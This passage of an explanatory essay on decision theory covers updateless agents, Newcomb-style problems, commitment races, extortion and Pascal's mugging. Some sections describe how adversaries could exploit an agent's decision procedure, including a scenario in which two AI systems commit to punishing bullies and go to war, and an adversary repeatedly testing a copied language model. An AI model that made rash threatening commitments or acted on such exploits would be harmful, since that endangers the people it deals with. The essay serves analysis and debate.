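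The first objection also applies to the traveller at the cash machine, who would rather keep his $1,000. An updateless agent can reply that his preferences are over policies, and that he still prefers the policy of paying. Gustafsson would presumably answer that the traveller has already received every benefit he could get from the policy. Paying in Nesov's case is harder to defend than ordinary resolute choice, because the agent never adopted a plan. She pays because of a plan she would have adopted if she had known about the game.

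If resolute choice is rational, money pumps are also much weaker arguments for expected utility, because people with cyclic preferences could avoid being exploited by sticking to a plan. Supporters of updateless theories then need another reason to rank policies by expected utility.

### Advice about what to commit to

MacAskill suggests that FDT may be answering a different question from CDT. CDT can be used to judge characters and rules as well as acts. It might imply that defecting against a twin is the right act, while being someone who cooperates is the right kind of person to be if others can recognize such people. On this view, the traveller should make himself into someone who pays, even though paying is a mistake once he is in the city. (Agents who all rush to commit themselves first may do badly, in what is known as a commitment race.)

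Yudkowsky and Soares reject this division. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to do the act without being bound, which avoids the need for the resources and foresight that binding requires.

The two views also recommend different acts when the prediction was made before the agent could change her character. A follower of CDT who could change her character today would become someone who takes one box whenever the prediction is made after the change. She would still take both boxes if the prediction was made before it, because nothing she does now can influence that prediction. A follower of FDT takes one box in both cases.

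## How an adversary could exploit an updateless agent

An updateless agent never pays for protection against its own later choices, but someone who knows its prior probabilities can look for a situation in which the plan that seemed best beforehand requires the agent to give them money.

### Lying about the coin

In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, a predictor tosses a coin, and when it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. He truthfully says that after heads he would have given the agent $10,000 if he had predicted that the agent would pay after tails. A liar can tell the same story without tossing a coin, predicting anything or having $10,000.

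An agent who can't tell the two apart needs a single policy for both. Let h be her prior probability of meeting an honest predictor and l her prior probability of meeting a liar. The policy of paying gains her $4,950 on average from an honest predictor, who asks for money only half the time, and loses her $100 to a liar, who always asks. Paying is therefore better than refusing if

$4,950 × h > $100 × l

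So she pays unless liars are at least 49.5 times as common as honest predictors. Just below that limit, she expects about 99 of every 100 requests to be fraudulent, and she still pays. (If a reputation for paying attracts liars, l has to include the ones it would attract.)

Followers of CDT and EDT lose nothing to this liar, since they would refuse to pay even an honest predictor. The scheme isn't a money pump, because the liar knows something the agent doesn't. It is closer to ordinary fraud, except that the liar never has to explain a broken promise, since the $10,000 was due only after heads and both agree that heads didn't happen.

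Her policy can still depend on how he behaves. Suppose the same man comes every week and says he has tossed a new coin. An honest predictor would hand over $10,000 about half the time, so he would rarely make several requests in a row. The chance that his first n − 1 tosses all land tails is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. She should therefore pay the nth request in a row only if liars are less than 49.5/2ⁿ⁻¹ times as common as honest predictors. For the first four requests, the limits are 49.5, 24.75, about 12.4 and about 6.2. An agent who thinks liars are ten times as common pays three times and then refuses, so the liar makes $300. Her prior hasn't changed, but her policy assigns different acts to a first request and a fourth.

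A cleverer liar could borrow a story from *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024), in which an honest predictor visits every week but always uses the same coin toss. If the coin landed tails, he asks for $100 every week, forever. If it landed heads, he gives the agent $10,000 each week that he predicts she would have paid after tails. The sums are the same each week, so an updateless agent who pays once keeps paying, provided each dollar matters as much to her as the last. An honest predictor whose coin landed tails would make the same long run of requests as the liar. A liar who tells this story can therefore collect every week from any updateless agent who values each dollar equally and whose prior favoured paying him the first time.

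### Racing to commit

An adversary can also tell the truth and simply commit himself first. In the game of Chicken, two drivers, Alice and Bob, speed towards each other, and each can swerve or dare. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, use payoffs like these, although they leave the small loss when both swerve unspecified:

| | Bob swerves | Bob dares |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | −0.5 each | Alice −1, Bob 0 |
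| Alice dares | Alice 0, Bob −1 | −10 each |

If Alice sees Bob throw his steering wheel out of the window, she should swerve, because losing 1 is better than losing 10. Bob wins by removing one of his own options. If both throw out their wheels before seeing the other do it, they crash.

In a game of Chicken, an updateless agent can commit to daring without disabling the steering wheel. Suppose Bob moves first and can predict Alice perfectly. If she follows CDT or EDT, she will swerve after seeing him dare, so he dares. If her policy is to dare whatever he does, he foresees that daring would lead to a crash, so he swerves. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes this as costless commitment and points out that it works better against opponents who predict more accurately.

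Always daring fails against an opponent who won't adapt. Let c be Alice's prior probability that Bob will dare whatever her policy is. Always daring is then worth −10c to her. If her policy is to swerve when he dares, he will dare whether or not he adapts, so that policy is worth −1. She should therefore always dare if c is below 1/10. But if Bob is also updateless and has the same prior about her, both dare and each loses 10. Each chose the best policy given their prior, but wrongly expected the other to adapt.

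Alice and Bob might avoid this by thinking harder about each other before committing. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that each has a motive not to. If Alice studies Bob and works out that he is committed to daring, her best response is to swerve. She would have done better to commit to daring before she found out, so that Bob would have to swerve when he studied her. The outcome depends on who learns of whose commitment, regardless of who commits first in time. Both would gain if both thought first, but each gains by committing before learning what the other will do.

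Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that commit early to punishing bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a different formula for a fair split. Years later they meet and end up at war, though neither meant to bully anyone. Kokotajlo describes his claims as weakly held and isn't certain the problem is big. The 1/10 threshold follows from the payoffs, but nobody has proved that capable agents would commit so rashly.

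Nobody has a general solution to commitment races. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that agents should refuse to simulate each other until they have committed themselves, but within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) reviews economists' formal models of commitment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, no unconditional commitment by one player leads to mutual cooperation, so later models let each player's commitment depend on the other's. The players then have to reveal their commitments or their source code, which may be impractical.

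### When refusing deters threats

Extortion has the same structure as Chicken. Suppose an extortionist demands $1,000 and threatens to do $10,000 of damage, though carrying out the threat would hurt him too. He has no reason to threaten someone he expects to refuse. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) argues that blackmailers would probably leave an AI system alone if they believed it would never pay.

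This works only on extortionists who can foresee a refusal and who respond to it. Some may be unable to predict their victims. Others may already have committed themselves to threatening everyone and carrying out every threat, perhaps because they expected most people to pay. Imagine 100 potential extortionists, some of whom nothing will deter:

| Number who can't be deterred | Total cost of refusing | Total cost of paying |
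|---|---|---|
| 5 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| 10 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 20 | $200,000 | $100,000 |

A victim who refuses to pay is harmed only by the extortionists who can't be deterred, while one who pays gets a demand from all 100. An updateless agent with a prior estimate of 20 undeterrable extortionists therefore pays, and the other 80, who would have left her alone if she refused, collect $80,000. If only 5 are in fact undeterrable, her policy costs her twice as much as refusing would have, and the other 95 profit from her mistake without having to commit themselves to anything.

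She would do better to pay only the extortionists who can't be deterred, if she could recognize them. But then every extortionist would want to become undeterrable as visibly and as early as possible, which starts another commitment race. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that giving AI agents the means to make credible promises may also let them make credible threats.

The scope of a policy of refusing threats is also hard to define. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* considers two agents who must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent who would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80, unless the other agent feels the same way, in which case both get nothing. Insisting on $80 seems close to blackmail, but insisting on $50 doesn't, and neither does a barista's refusal to sell a latte for less than $3.95.

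Yudkowsky's reply doesn't require a sharp line. Suppose two people are splitting $10, he thinks $5 each is fair, and the other person demands $6. He would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. At 83%, the demand earns the other person $4.98 on average, less than the $5 they would get by asking for the fair share, and Yudkowsky still gets his $4 most of the time. This holds however early the other person committed to the demand.

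The same method works in Chicken. If Alice thinks it fair for both to swerve, she can respond to Bob's commitment to dare by swerving 94% of the time. Bob then averages −0.6 by daring, which is worse than the −0.5 he would get if both swerved. To deter him, Alice accepts an average of −1.54 if he dares anyway. That is slightly worse than the −1 she would get by always swerving, but she avoids most of the crashes that come with never swerving.

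This makes an unfair commitment unprofitable, so it works well against an adversary who cares about his expected payoff and can foresee her response. It doesn't prevent losses when two people sincerely disagree about what is fair, or when the other side committed without considering how she would respond. Yudkowsky presents it as the kind of behaviour a solution should produce, but doesn't claim to have derived it from a general theory.

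Another approach tries to make every possible outcome less damaging without settling the dispute about fairness. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies such commitments, known as safe Pareto improvements. In its example, two countries dispute a sea passage opened by melting ice and agree to settle the matter through a substitute "token game". The improvement holds however the dispute turns out, given usually mild assumptions about how the players' behaviour in the token game relates to what they would have done in the original. This formal result doesn't determine who gets the passage.

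### When the coin is a digit of pi

The liar is a harder problem for updateless agents when the uncertain fact is mathematical. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (Nesov, 2009) replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. The predictor tells the agent that the digit is 8 and that he is asking her for $100 because it is even. If it had been odd, he would have given her $10,000, provided she would have paid if it was even. Before she works out the digit, even and odd seem equally likely to her, so the policy of paying is again worth $4,950.

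Unlike a coin, which could have landed the other way, the digit could not have been odd, and the agent can check it herself. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* points out that consistency seems to require her to keep a fixed set of probabilities about mathematics. She would then keep paying even when the answer was as obvious to her as 2 + 2 = 4.

It is also unclear what the predictor is supposed to predict. In Nesov's version, he replaces the result of the step in the agent's program that tests the digit with the opposite result, then runs the altered program. That makes sense if the digit enters her reasoning at a single point. One reader asked what the predictor would do if the question were whether 0 is even, since much of the agent's other reasoning depends on that fact. Another argued that the answer would be more or less arbitrary, because it would depend on the predictor's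 own program. An agent who knew that program and expected a large enough reward would rewrite herself to get the answer he pays for.

An adversary can exploit this version without saying anything false. He looks up the digits of pi, picks an even one, and promises $10,000 if it turns out to be odd. He would keep the promise, but he knows he will never have to. When a reader raised this problem, Nesov replied that the predictor isn't trying to win and decides to run the game independently of the digit. An agent can't check that, so her policy has to allow for people who choose their digits carefully. By the same calculation as before, she pays unless they are at least 49.5 times as common as people who don't.

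### Holding firm and learning

An agent who acted on her latest beliefs would stop paying once she had calculated the digit. If she expected to play Nesov's game, she would have a reason not to calculate it, although knowing more mathematics might help her in many other ways. Martín Soto, who has worked on the problem with Demski, thinks this conflict is unavoidable. An agent whose action depends on a fact can respond well to that fact, but anyone who controls or predicts it can influence her. For example, Alice avoids crashes by watching what Bob does, but Bob can use this to make her swerve.

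The agent might try to learn everything first and then decide which facts to use. Soto objects that this decision would depend on everything the agent had learned, so an adversary could influence it in the same way. If the decision didn't depend on what she had learned, she would be back to following her prior.

Yudkowsky replies that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because her policy already includes the best response to whatever she might learn, even if that response is to ignore a fact that would hurt her to use. Soto agrees, but he thinks the difficulty then moves to the prior, which must determine in advance which facts she should respond to and how. Agents with different priors will respond differently, and their policies may conflict when they meet. He compares updateless choice to betting everything on one's prior being right. His argument is informal, and he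 allows that capable agents might find reliable ways to tell which facts are safe to learn.

A prior can also leave something out. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), updateless theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. In an example from Macé and colleagues, Alice has never imagined a driver who would dare regardless of her policy, so she plans to always dare. Then she sees Bob dare, and the possibility occurs to her.

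If she is "closed-minded", she keeps to her plan. An ordinary Bob would have foreseen this and swerved, but she will crash into a Bob who always dares. If she is "open-minded", she asks what prior she should have had at the start and follows the best policy under that prior. Suppose she decides she should have given each kind of Bob a probability of one half. Daring is then worth −5 and swerving −1, so she swerves. An ordinary Bob can foresee this too, so he dares in order to make her consider that he might be the kind who always dares. He gets 0 instead of −1, and she loses 1.

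Macé and colleagues conclude that no rule can always be both optimal by the agent's revised prior and safe from this kind of manipulation. This is proved, because one example is enough to establish it under their definitions. They prefer the optimal rule, even though adversaries will sometimes exploit it.

Demski also defends open-mindedness, because he thinks a strictly updateless agent may never learn. Suppose her prior gave a 50% chance to a world run by lizards, who reward anyone whose policy in other worlds is to update in the ordinary way. If the reward is large enough, she will refuse to pay Nesov's predictor on Earth, even though she knows she isn't in the lizards' world. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world she is in, but a broad prior includes many worlds like the lizards' world.

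One remedy he considers is to have her update on each fact eventually, but slowly. She would still pay predictors who toss a new coin each time, but at some point she would stop paying the one who keeps returning with the same toss, and she would also stop making weekly payments to the liar. Another remedy is to treat her prior as a bargain between hypotheses, so that she would not make unlimited sacrifices in other possible worlds for the sake of any single one. Demski calls his sketch of this idea hand-wavy.

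One objection is that an agent who updates, even slowly, will want to change herself into one who doesn't. Demski answers that he knows of no theorem showing that an updateless agent would want to remain updateless. If she sees that her broad prior contains a lot of nonsense, she might prefer to become an agent who learns.

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, is no longer sure that it is on the right track. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he lists problems he considers unsolved, including commitment races, how to reason about false mathematical suppositions, and what to do about people who care specifically about themselves, since the theory assigns utilities to whole histories of the world. The theory also assumes that agents can inspect their own source code to work out whose choices match theirs, which humans can't do.

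In another problem on his list, followers of CDT could profit from updateless agents without making threats. Suppose 90% of a population are updateless agents and 10% follow CDT, and nobody can tell which is which. They meet in random pairs and play the twins' prisoner's dilemma once, for the same prizes of up to $1,001,000. If the updateless agents all cooperate, they average 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, far more than the $1,000 each would get if everyone defected. The followers of CDT defect and average 0.9 × $1,001,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $901,000. They keep this $1,000 advantage as long as they are rare and nobody can recognize them.

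## How accurately an adversary must predict, and whether anyone can

Most of the schemes so far rely on someone who can predict what the agent will do. They often need less accuracy than the stories suggest:

| Scheme | Who loses | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Offer | Followers of CDT | Above 50% |
| Selling the right not to look in Newcomb's opaque box | Followers of EDT | Above 50.05% |
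| XOR Blackmail, with a 1% chance of termites | Followers of EDT | Above about 51.3% |
| Newcomb Coin Toss, with the box priced at $3,000 | Followers of EDT | Above about 96.8% |

The figure for XOR Blackmail applies to a predictor that is equally accurate whether or not the house has termites. An adversary might reach these levels of accuracy by collecting statistics about similar people, copying the agent's decision procedure, or simulating everything the agent thinks.

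### Predicting from statistics

Some philosophers doubt that anyone could face a real Newcomb problem. Ahmed wrote in 2014 that a version with a 90% accurate predictor "never has faced and never will face any real person". José Luis Bermúdez concluded in 2018 that none of the real-life examples others had proposed qualified. He challenged defenders of the problem to describe a complete case and explain how a rational person in it could arrive at the necessary probabilities.

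Neal responds to this challenge with his statistical predictor, who sorts people by traits such as education, height and brain volume and knows how often each group takes one box. Suppose 80% of people belong to group A, where 5% take one box, and 20% belong to group B, where 55% do. If she always predicts the more common choice in a person's group, she correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. She can make these rates equal by predicting one box for everyone in group B and for a random 14% of group A. She then predicts 77% of each type correctly.

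Collecting the statistics is harder, because people may not do what they say they would do in a hypothetical case. Neal's predictor therefore has to deceive her first subjects with faked evidence that her accuracy is, say, 80%. She records what they choose. If the records show that she could have predicted their choices with only 70% accuracy, she announces 70% to a new sample and tries again, until she can achieve the accuracy she announces. From then on, she is telling participants the truth. Neal admits that this process could end at 50%, but he thinks it would probably end higher. It needs no new technology, though he doesn't expect anyone to carry it out, given the cost and the ethics.

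The participant must also believe that the stated accuracy applies to her. In one story Neal discusses, a contestant knows that the predictor asked her only whether she was a philosophy student, and that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes. She can work out that the opaque box is empty, so EDT also recommends taking both. The predictor can prevent this by keeping the categories secret, or by using traits that people don't know they have.

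Even someone who knows which group she belongs to may not lose much confidence in the prediction. Suppose the groups make up 80% and 20% of the population, the announced accuracy is 70%, and she has no idea how either group tends to choose. Neal calculates that she should think the prediction is 72% likely to be right if she belongs to the larger group and 63% likely if she belongs to the smaller one. EDT still recommends taking one box in both cases.

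Neal is almost certain that a predictor of this kind could be more than 50.05% accurate. He is less sure that real participants, who know a great deal about themselves, would think that figure applied to them. It is enough for his argument that people can easily imagine such a case.

An adversary would find it easier to carry out the scheme against followers of CDT. The buyer in the Adversarial Offer wants one of the boxes however accurate he thinks the seller is, so the seller only has to predict correctly more than half the time. Eva and the homeowner with the termite letter pay because they treat their own choices as evidence, so an adversary would also have to convince them that he could predict those choices.

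### How predictable people are

Oesterheld and Conitzer cite a program that plays rock-paper-scissors online, a game with a similar structure to their offer. By October 2020 it had played about 2.2 million rounds and won about 62% of those that weren't ties. A seller with that accuracy could make up to about 23 cents on each box. But the program can study a player's earlier moves, while the seller may have only one chance to predict what a buyer will do.

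The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published an experiment with Newcomb's problem in 1992. They falsely told 40 people that a program had predicted their choice from their answers to earlier questions about prisoner's dilemmas, and 65% took only one box. Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule, based on the earlier answers, that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal points out that these figures probably overstate how well the rule would work on other people, because Shafir and Tversky chose it using the same 40 people.

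Some people also give up money because they believe in a prediction that nobody has made. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards*, offered people a box with $1 and a second box with either $3 or nothing. In their first study, 41% took only the second box when they falsely believed an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when they believed a random wheel had filled the box. In a larger study, 42% to 45% did so with the supposed AI prediction and 15% without it.

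EDT doesn't fully explain these choices. With these prizes, it recommends taking one box only if the predictor is right more than two-thirds of the time. In the larger study, participants thought on average that the AI would be right about 62% of the time. At that accuracy, taking one box is worth an average of 0.62 × $3 = $1.86, and taking both is worth 0.62 × $1 + 0.38 × $4 = $2.14. People who took one box didn't rate the AI as significantly more accurate than people who took both did. Naito and Shirado suggest that the one-boxers saw the prediction and their choice as linked, and then acted as they expected themselves to act.

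Taking one box reduced the group's earnings by 10.7% if the second box was always full and by 42.9% if it was always empty. Someone running such a game could therefore save money by leaving the box empty and claiming to have an AI. The players would miss out on a gain, but they wouldn't lose anything they already had.

In another of Naito and Shirado's studies, 101 people played five rounds against an AI that always "predicted" they would take both boxes. The prediction was right for 48.5% of them in the first round and 69.3% in the last, because more of them took both boxes as they saw the results. This isn't the kind of accuracy that EDT needs, because the prediction was the same whatever people chose.

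### One prediction for everyone

Neal thinks that people who face a statistical predictor should take both boxes, as CDT recommends. To support this, he invents an impersonal version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone.

Suppose the participants are adults in Toronto, who know that either 80% or 20% of them would take one box. If most would take one box, the predictor fills everyone's opaque box. If most would take both, she leaves all of them empty. Consider a participant who thinks the two possibilities are equally likely and sees herself as a typical Torontonian. If she takes one box, the probability that most others would do the same is

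(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Under EDT, taking one box is worth $800,000 and taking both is worth $201,000, so she should take one. But everyone's opaque box has the same contents, so the two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers. The one-boxers expect more money than the two-boxers do because each group takes its own choice as a sign of what the majority would do.

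An evidential decision theorist could compare cities instead of neighbours, since people in a city of one-boxers would be far richer than those in a city of two-boxers. Neal considers a similar comparison for the prisoner's dilemma and replies that people can't control which group they belong to.

Neal then extends the argument to the ordinary Newcomb problem, where a participant usually doesn't know why her choice tends to match the prediction. The explanation could involve her genes, her religion or the books she has read. Neal argues that if she knew the full causal explanation, she would clearly do best to take both boxes, just as the smoker with the lesion does best to smoke. Since this is true of every possible explanation, he concludes that she should also take both boxes when she doesn't know which one is correct. Ahmed rejects a similar argument by the philosopher John Pollock. Once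 the participant learns the relevant facts, her choice is no longer evidence about what is in the box, so Ahmed thinks she faces a different problem, which may have a different answer.

Neal sees prisoner's dilemmas and large elections as real-life problems similar to the impersonal one. For a prisoner's dilemma with the same prizes as the twins', he calculates that EDT recommends cooperating as long as the player knows less about other people than she would from watching about 1,000 similar people, half of whom cooperated. If she knows more, her own choice adds too little evidence about the other player to justify cooperating.

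Neal's election example is less favourable to EDT. A liberal voter is both tolerant and conscientious, and she knows that most conscientious people are conservative. She treats her decision to vote as evidence about whether other conscientious people will vote, but not about whether anyone else will. Under EDT she should stay at home even if voting is no trouble to her, because her voting would be a sign of high conservative turnout, and Neal finds this reasoning bizarre.

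### Simulating the chooser

Neal doubts that statistics alone could make a predictor nearly perfect. A person's choice might depend on whether she recalls a certain memory, or on whether her pencil breaks while she does the sums. He thinks a predictor would have to scan her brain in detail and simulate both her thoughts and the room around her to be right 99.99% of the time, which is far beyond current technology. Quantum physics also rules out a perfect copy, and nobody knows whether a rougher one would be accurate enough. Neal suspects that some people would still choose differently from their simulations.

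Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. The simulation would then be conscious, and the chooser couldn't tell whether she was real or simulated, as in his reply to Newcomb insurance.

This changes what CDT recommends. If the chooser is the real participant, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real participant's box. Neal gives each possibility a probability of one half, so the expected gain from taking one box is

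0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

CDT therefore recommends taking one box, and would do so even if she thought her chance of being the simulation was only about one in a thousand. Many people find one-boxing most attractive when the predictor is almost never wrong, and if Neal is right, CDT also recommends it in that case.

The argument requires the simulated person to care what happens to the real one, even though she will probably cease to exist soon after choosing. Neal thinks it would be bizarre not to care, since she can never be sure that she isn't the real one. If she didn't care, CDT would again recommend taking both boxes. The argument also fails if simulations aren't conscious, because a conscious chooser would then know that she was real. Another objection is that someone who might be a simulation isn't facing Newcomb's problem, since her choice may come before the predictor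 fills the box. Neal replies that a Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect predictor would then be impossible.

A predictor with imperfect simulations might run three of them and predict the majority choice. Neal calculates that the best policy is then to take one box with a probability of about 99.98%, which earns 8 cents more on average than always taking one box. The small chance of taking both boxes helps because the real participant sometimes takes both when most of her simulations have taken one.

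An adversary would rarely need this much accuracy. Of the schemes in the table, only Newcomb Coin Toss may require more accuracy than a statistical predictor can achieve, and a lower price for the box would reduce the requirement to an achievable level.

### Predicting a computer program

A computer program can be much easier to predict than a person, because anyone with its code can run a copy first. Neal points out that the prediction would be perfect if the program's surroundings were also artificial and the copy received the same inputs. A live video feed, or random numbers that the predictor couldn't reproduce, would make the prediction imperfect. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that a predictor could, in principle, use an atom-by-atom copy to predict any physical agent that doesn't choose at random.

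Neal doesn't assume that a program should choose as a person would. He isn't sure, for example, whether a program and its exact copy would be two conscious beings or one.

A program that learns by trial and error may come to act as CDT recommends even if nobody designed it to. Many such programs estimate the average reward from each action and favour the action with the highest estimate. James Bell and colleagues showed in 2021 that when rewards depend on the program's policy, these programs can settle only on ratifiable policies.

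For example, suppose the clear box holds $1, the opaque box holds $10 or nothing, and the predictor can read the program's policy. While the program nearly always takes only the opaque box, the predictor nearly always fills it. When the program occasionally takes both, it usually gets $11 instead of $10, so it learns to take both more often. The predictor then stops filling the opaque box, and the program ends up with $1 a round.

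Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, used the same prizes to test an agent that ranks whole policies. An infra-Bayesian agent can consider several hypotheses without assigning probabilities to them, and it chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected reward. Let p be the probability that its policy takes one box and α the predictor's accuracy. The predictor reads the policy and predicts one box with probability

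p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

If the predictor's accuracy, α, is 1, it forecasts one box exactly as often as the agent takes one. If α is 0.5, it guesses at random. An agent that switches from always taking both boxes to always taking one gains an average of 10 × (2α − 1) dollars from the opaque box and loses the $1 in the clear box, so taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy for the predictor's accuracy.

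In this test, Aryal and colleagues told the agent at the start what the prizes were and how accurate the predictor was, so it had nothing to learn. The result confirms that ranking policies works when the agent has a correct model of the predictor, but doesn't show that the agent could discover from experience that someone was predicting it.

Researchers have also asked language models about these problems. Epoch AI reports results on DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. 407 have objectively correct answers, and 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues found that more capable models were more likely to favour one-boxing. *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, a LessWrong post about models from early 2026, reports that they take one box in Newcomb's Problem, smoke in the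 smoking lesion problem and answer one third in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Functional decision theory recommends taking one box and smoking, though a follower of EDT who accepts the tickle defence would do the same. Training can change these attitudes. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* found this shift in the Chinese model Kimi K2.6. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) measures how similar two models are by how often they give the same answers to Newcomb-like questions. Random answers would match about 34% of the time. A model's answers to a questionnaire may not match what it would do with real money, but an adversary who has a copy of the model can test it on the actual offer as many times as he likes.

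## Pascal's mugging and how it works on an expected-utility maximiser

Pascal's mugging works on someone who maximizes expected utility and whose utility is unbounded, meaning that for any outcome, another is better by as much as one likes. The mugger only needs to know these two facts about his victim, and no one has to predict what she will do. He promises or threatens something so enormous that even a tiny chance of it outweighs the money he wants.

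In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) named the problem after Pascal's Wager, the argument that any chance of infinite happiness in heaven is worth the sacrifices of a religious life. His mugger demands $5 and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. This number is too large to write out in digits, but it is finite, so a critic can't dismiss the threat by objecting to infinite utilities.

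### A wallet for 1,000 quadrillion happy days

The best-known version is Bostrom's (2009) dialogue *Pascal's mugging*. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers Blaise Pascal a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet, which contains 10 livres, the mugger will bring him ten times as much tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 1,000 and refuses. The mugger then offers 2,000 times as much, which would be worth 20 livres on average if the chance were still one in 1,000. But Pascal thinks he is much less likely to see 20,000 livres than 100, because he doubts the mugger has that much money.

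The mugger gets around this by claiming magical powers that can produce any finite amount of happiness. He asks how likely it is that he has these powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. Pascal values every happy day equally, and his wallet is worth one happy day to him, which the mugger calls 1 util. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days, or 10¹⁸:

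10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 utils

After subtracting the wallet, Pascal expects to gain 99 utils, so he pays.

If Pascal makes a mistake, it may be that he names a single probability for every promise before he hears the promise. Whatever probability he names, the mugger can promise enough days to offset it. If Pascal had said 10⁻¹⁰⁰, a promise of 10¹⁰² days would also have had an expected value of 100 utils.

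He could let the probability depend on the promise, as he did with the 20,000 livres. Let p(u) be the probability that paying brings him u extra days. The deal is worth taking if p(u) × u is more than 1, so its value depends on how quickly p(u) falls:

| Probability of receiving u days | Value of a promise of 10¹⁸ days | Value of a promise of 10³⁴ days |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁶, whatever u is | 100 | 10¹⁸ |
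| 10⁻¹⁶ / √u | 0.0000001 | 10 |
| 1 / (2u) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the second rule, Pascal becomes more sceptical as the promise grows, but the mugger still wins by promising more. Pascal is safe only if the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows, as in the last row.

*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues the dialogue with a Pascal who tries this defence. He puts the chance of receiving x days at 1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000)), so no promise has an expected value of more than a millionth of a day. The mugger replies that his boss has arranged for 2ˣ of his colleagues to silently promise the same x days. Pascal gives this story one chance in 10¹⁸. But if x is 100, the colleagues' promises still have a combined expected value of more than 100,000 days. Pascal can switch to a function that falls faster as x grows, but the mugger objects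 that Pascal would do so only to avoid paying.

### Short programs for enormous numbers

Pascal would have a better answer to the mugger if a general method of assigning probabilities made them fall fast enough to offset larger promised payoffs. One candidate is Solomonoff induction, which treats each hypothesis as a computer program and gives longer programs lower prior probabilities. Every extra bit halves the probability, so a hypothesis that takes 20 bits to specify starts at about one in a million.

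This is enough to deal with Bostrom's mugger. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) says he would happily give a stranger's claim to such powers a probability below one in 10¹⁸, or about 60 bits. Even a promise to save a googol of lives (10¹⁰⁰) might fail, because 332 bits of complexity would cancel it out, and a full description of the mugger, his motives and the world he comes from could easily be longer than that.

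But a short program can produce a much larger number. Yudkowsky uses a notation in which each additional arrow repeats the previous operation:

- 3↑3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27
- 3↑↑3 = 3↑(3↑3) = 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987
- 3↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑(3↑↑3), a tower of exponents containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes

Adding another arrow makes the program only slightly longer. If the arrow adds ten bits, the prior probability falls by a factor of 1,024, while the number of lives at stake grows by a factor too large to write out. The mugger can therefore promise enough lives to outweigh the low probability given by a prior based on program length, even if Pascal waits to hear the promise before naming a probability.

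A prior could also penalise programs that need a lot of time or memory to run. Yudkowsky doubts that such a penalty would lead to true beliefs. It would favour the hypothesis that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, because simulating a backdrop takes much less computation than simulating galaxies.

He was concerned about an AI system designed to reason this way. A person would probably laugh at the mugger and keep the $5, but such a system would act on the result of the calculation.

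### Expected utilities that don't converge

The mugger's calculation includes only his own promise. A thorough expected-utility maximiser would also have to consider every other way that paying or refusing might have enormous consequences. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that for some agents the resulting expected utility is undefined.

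The agent feeds a number into an unknown environment, which returns another number, and it assigns a utility to what comes back. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits its observations so far.
- These probabilities stay above some positive function that a computer could calculate from each hypothesis's place in a numbered list of programs.
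- The size of the utilities, whether positive or negative, stays above some computable function that grows without limit.

Under these assumptions, the expected utility of any input the agent hasn't yet tried is undefined. To prove this, de Blanc lets B(n) be the largest output that any program numbered up to n gives for the untried input. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each value of B(n), there is a hypothesis on which the input leads to a utility at least that large in absolute value. But the hypotheses' probabilities can shrink only at a computable rate. Infinitely many terms in the expected-utility sum therefore have an absolute value of at least 1, so the sum doesn't converge.

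*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to agents that choose policies for repeated interaction with an environment. Suppose utility depends on what the agent perceives. If it is unbounded both above and below, in a way a computer could detect, every policy's expected utility is undefined. If it is known to be unbounded only above, each policy's expected utility is either undefined or infinite.

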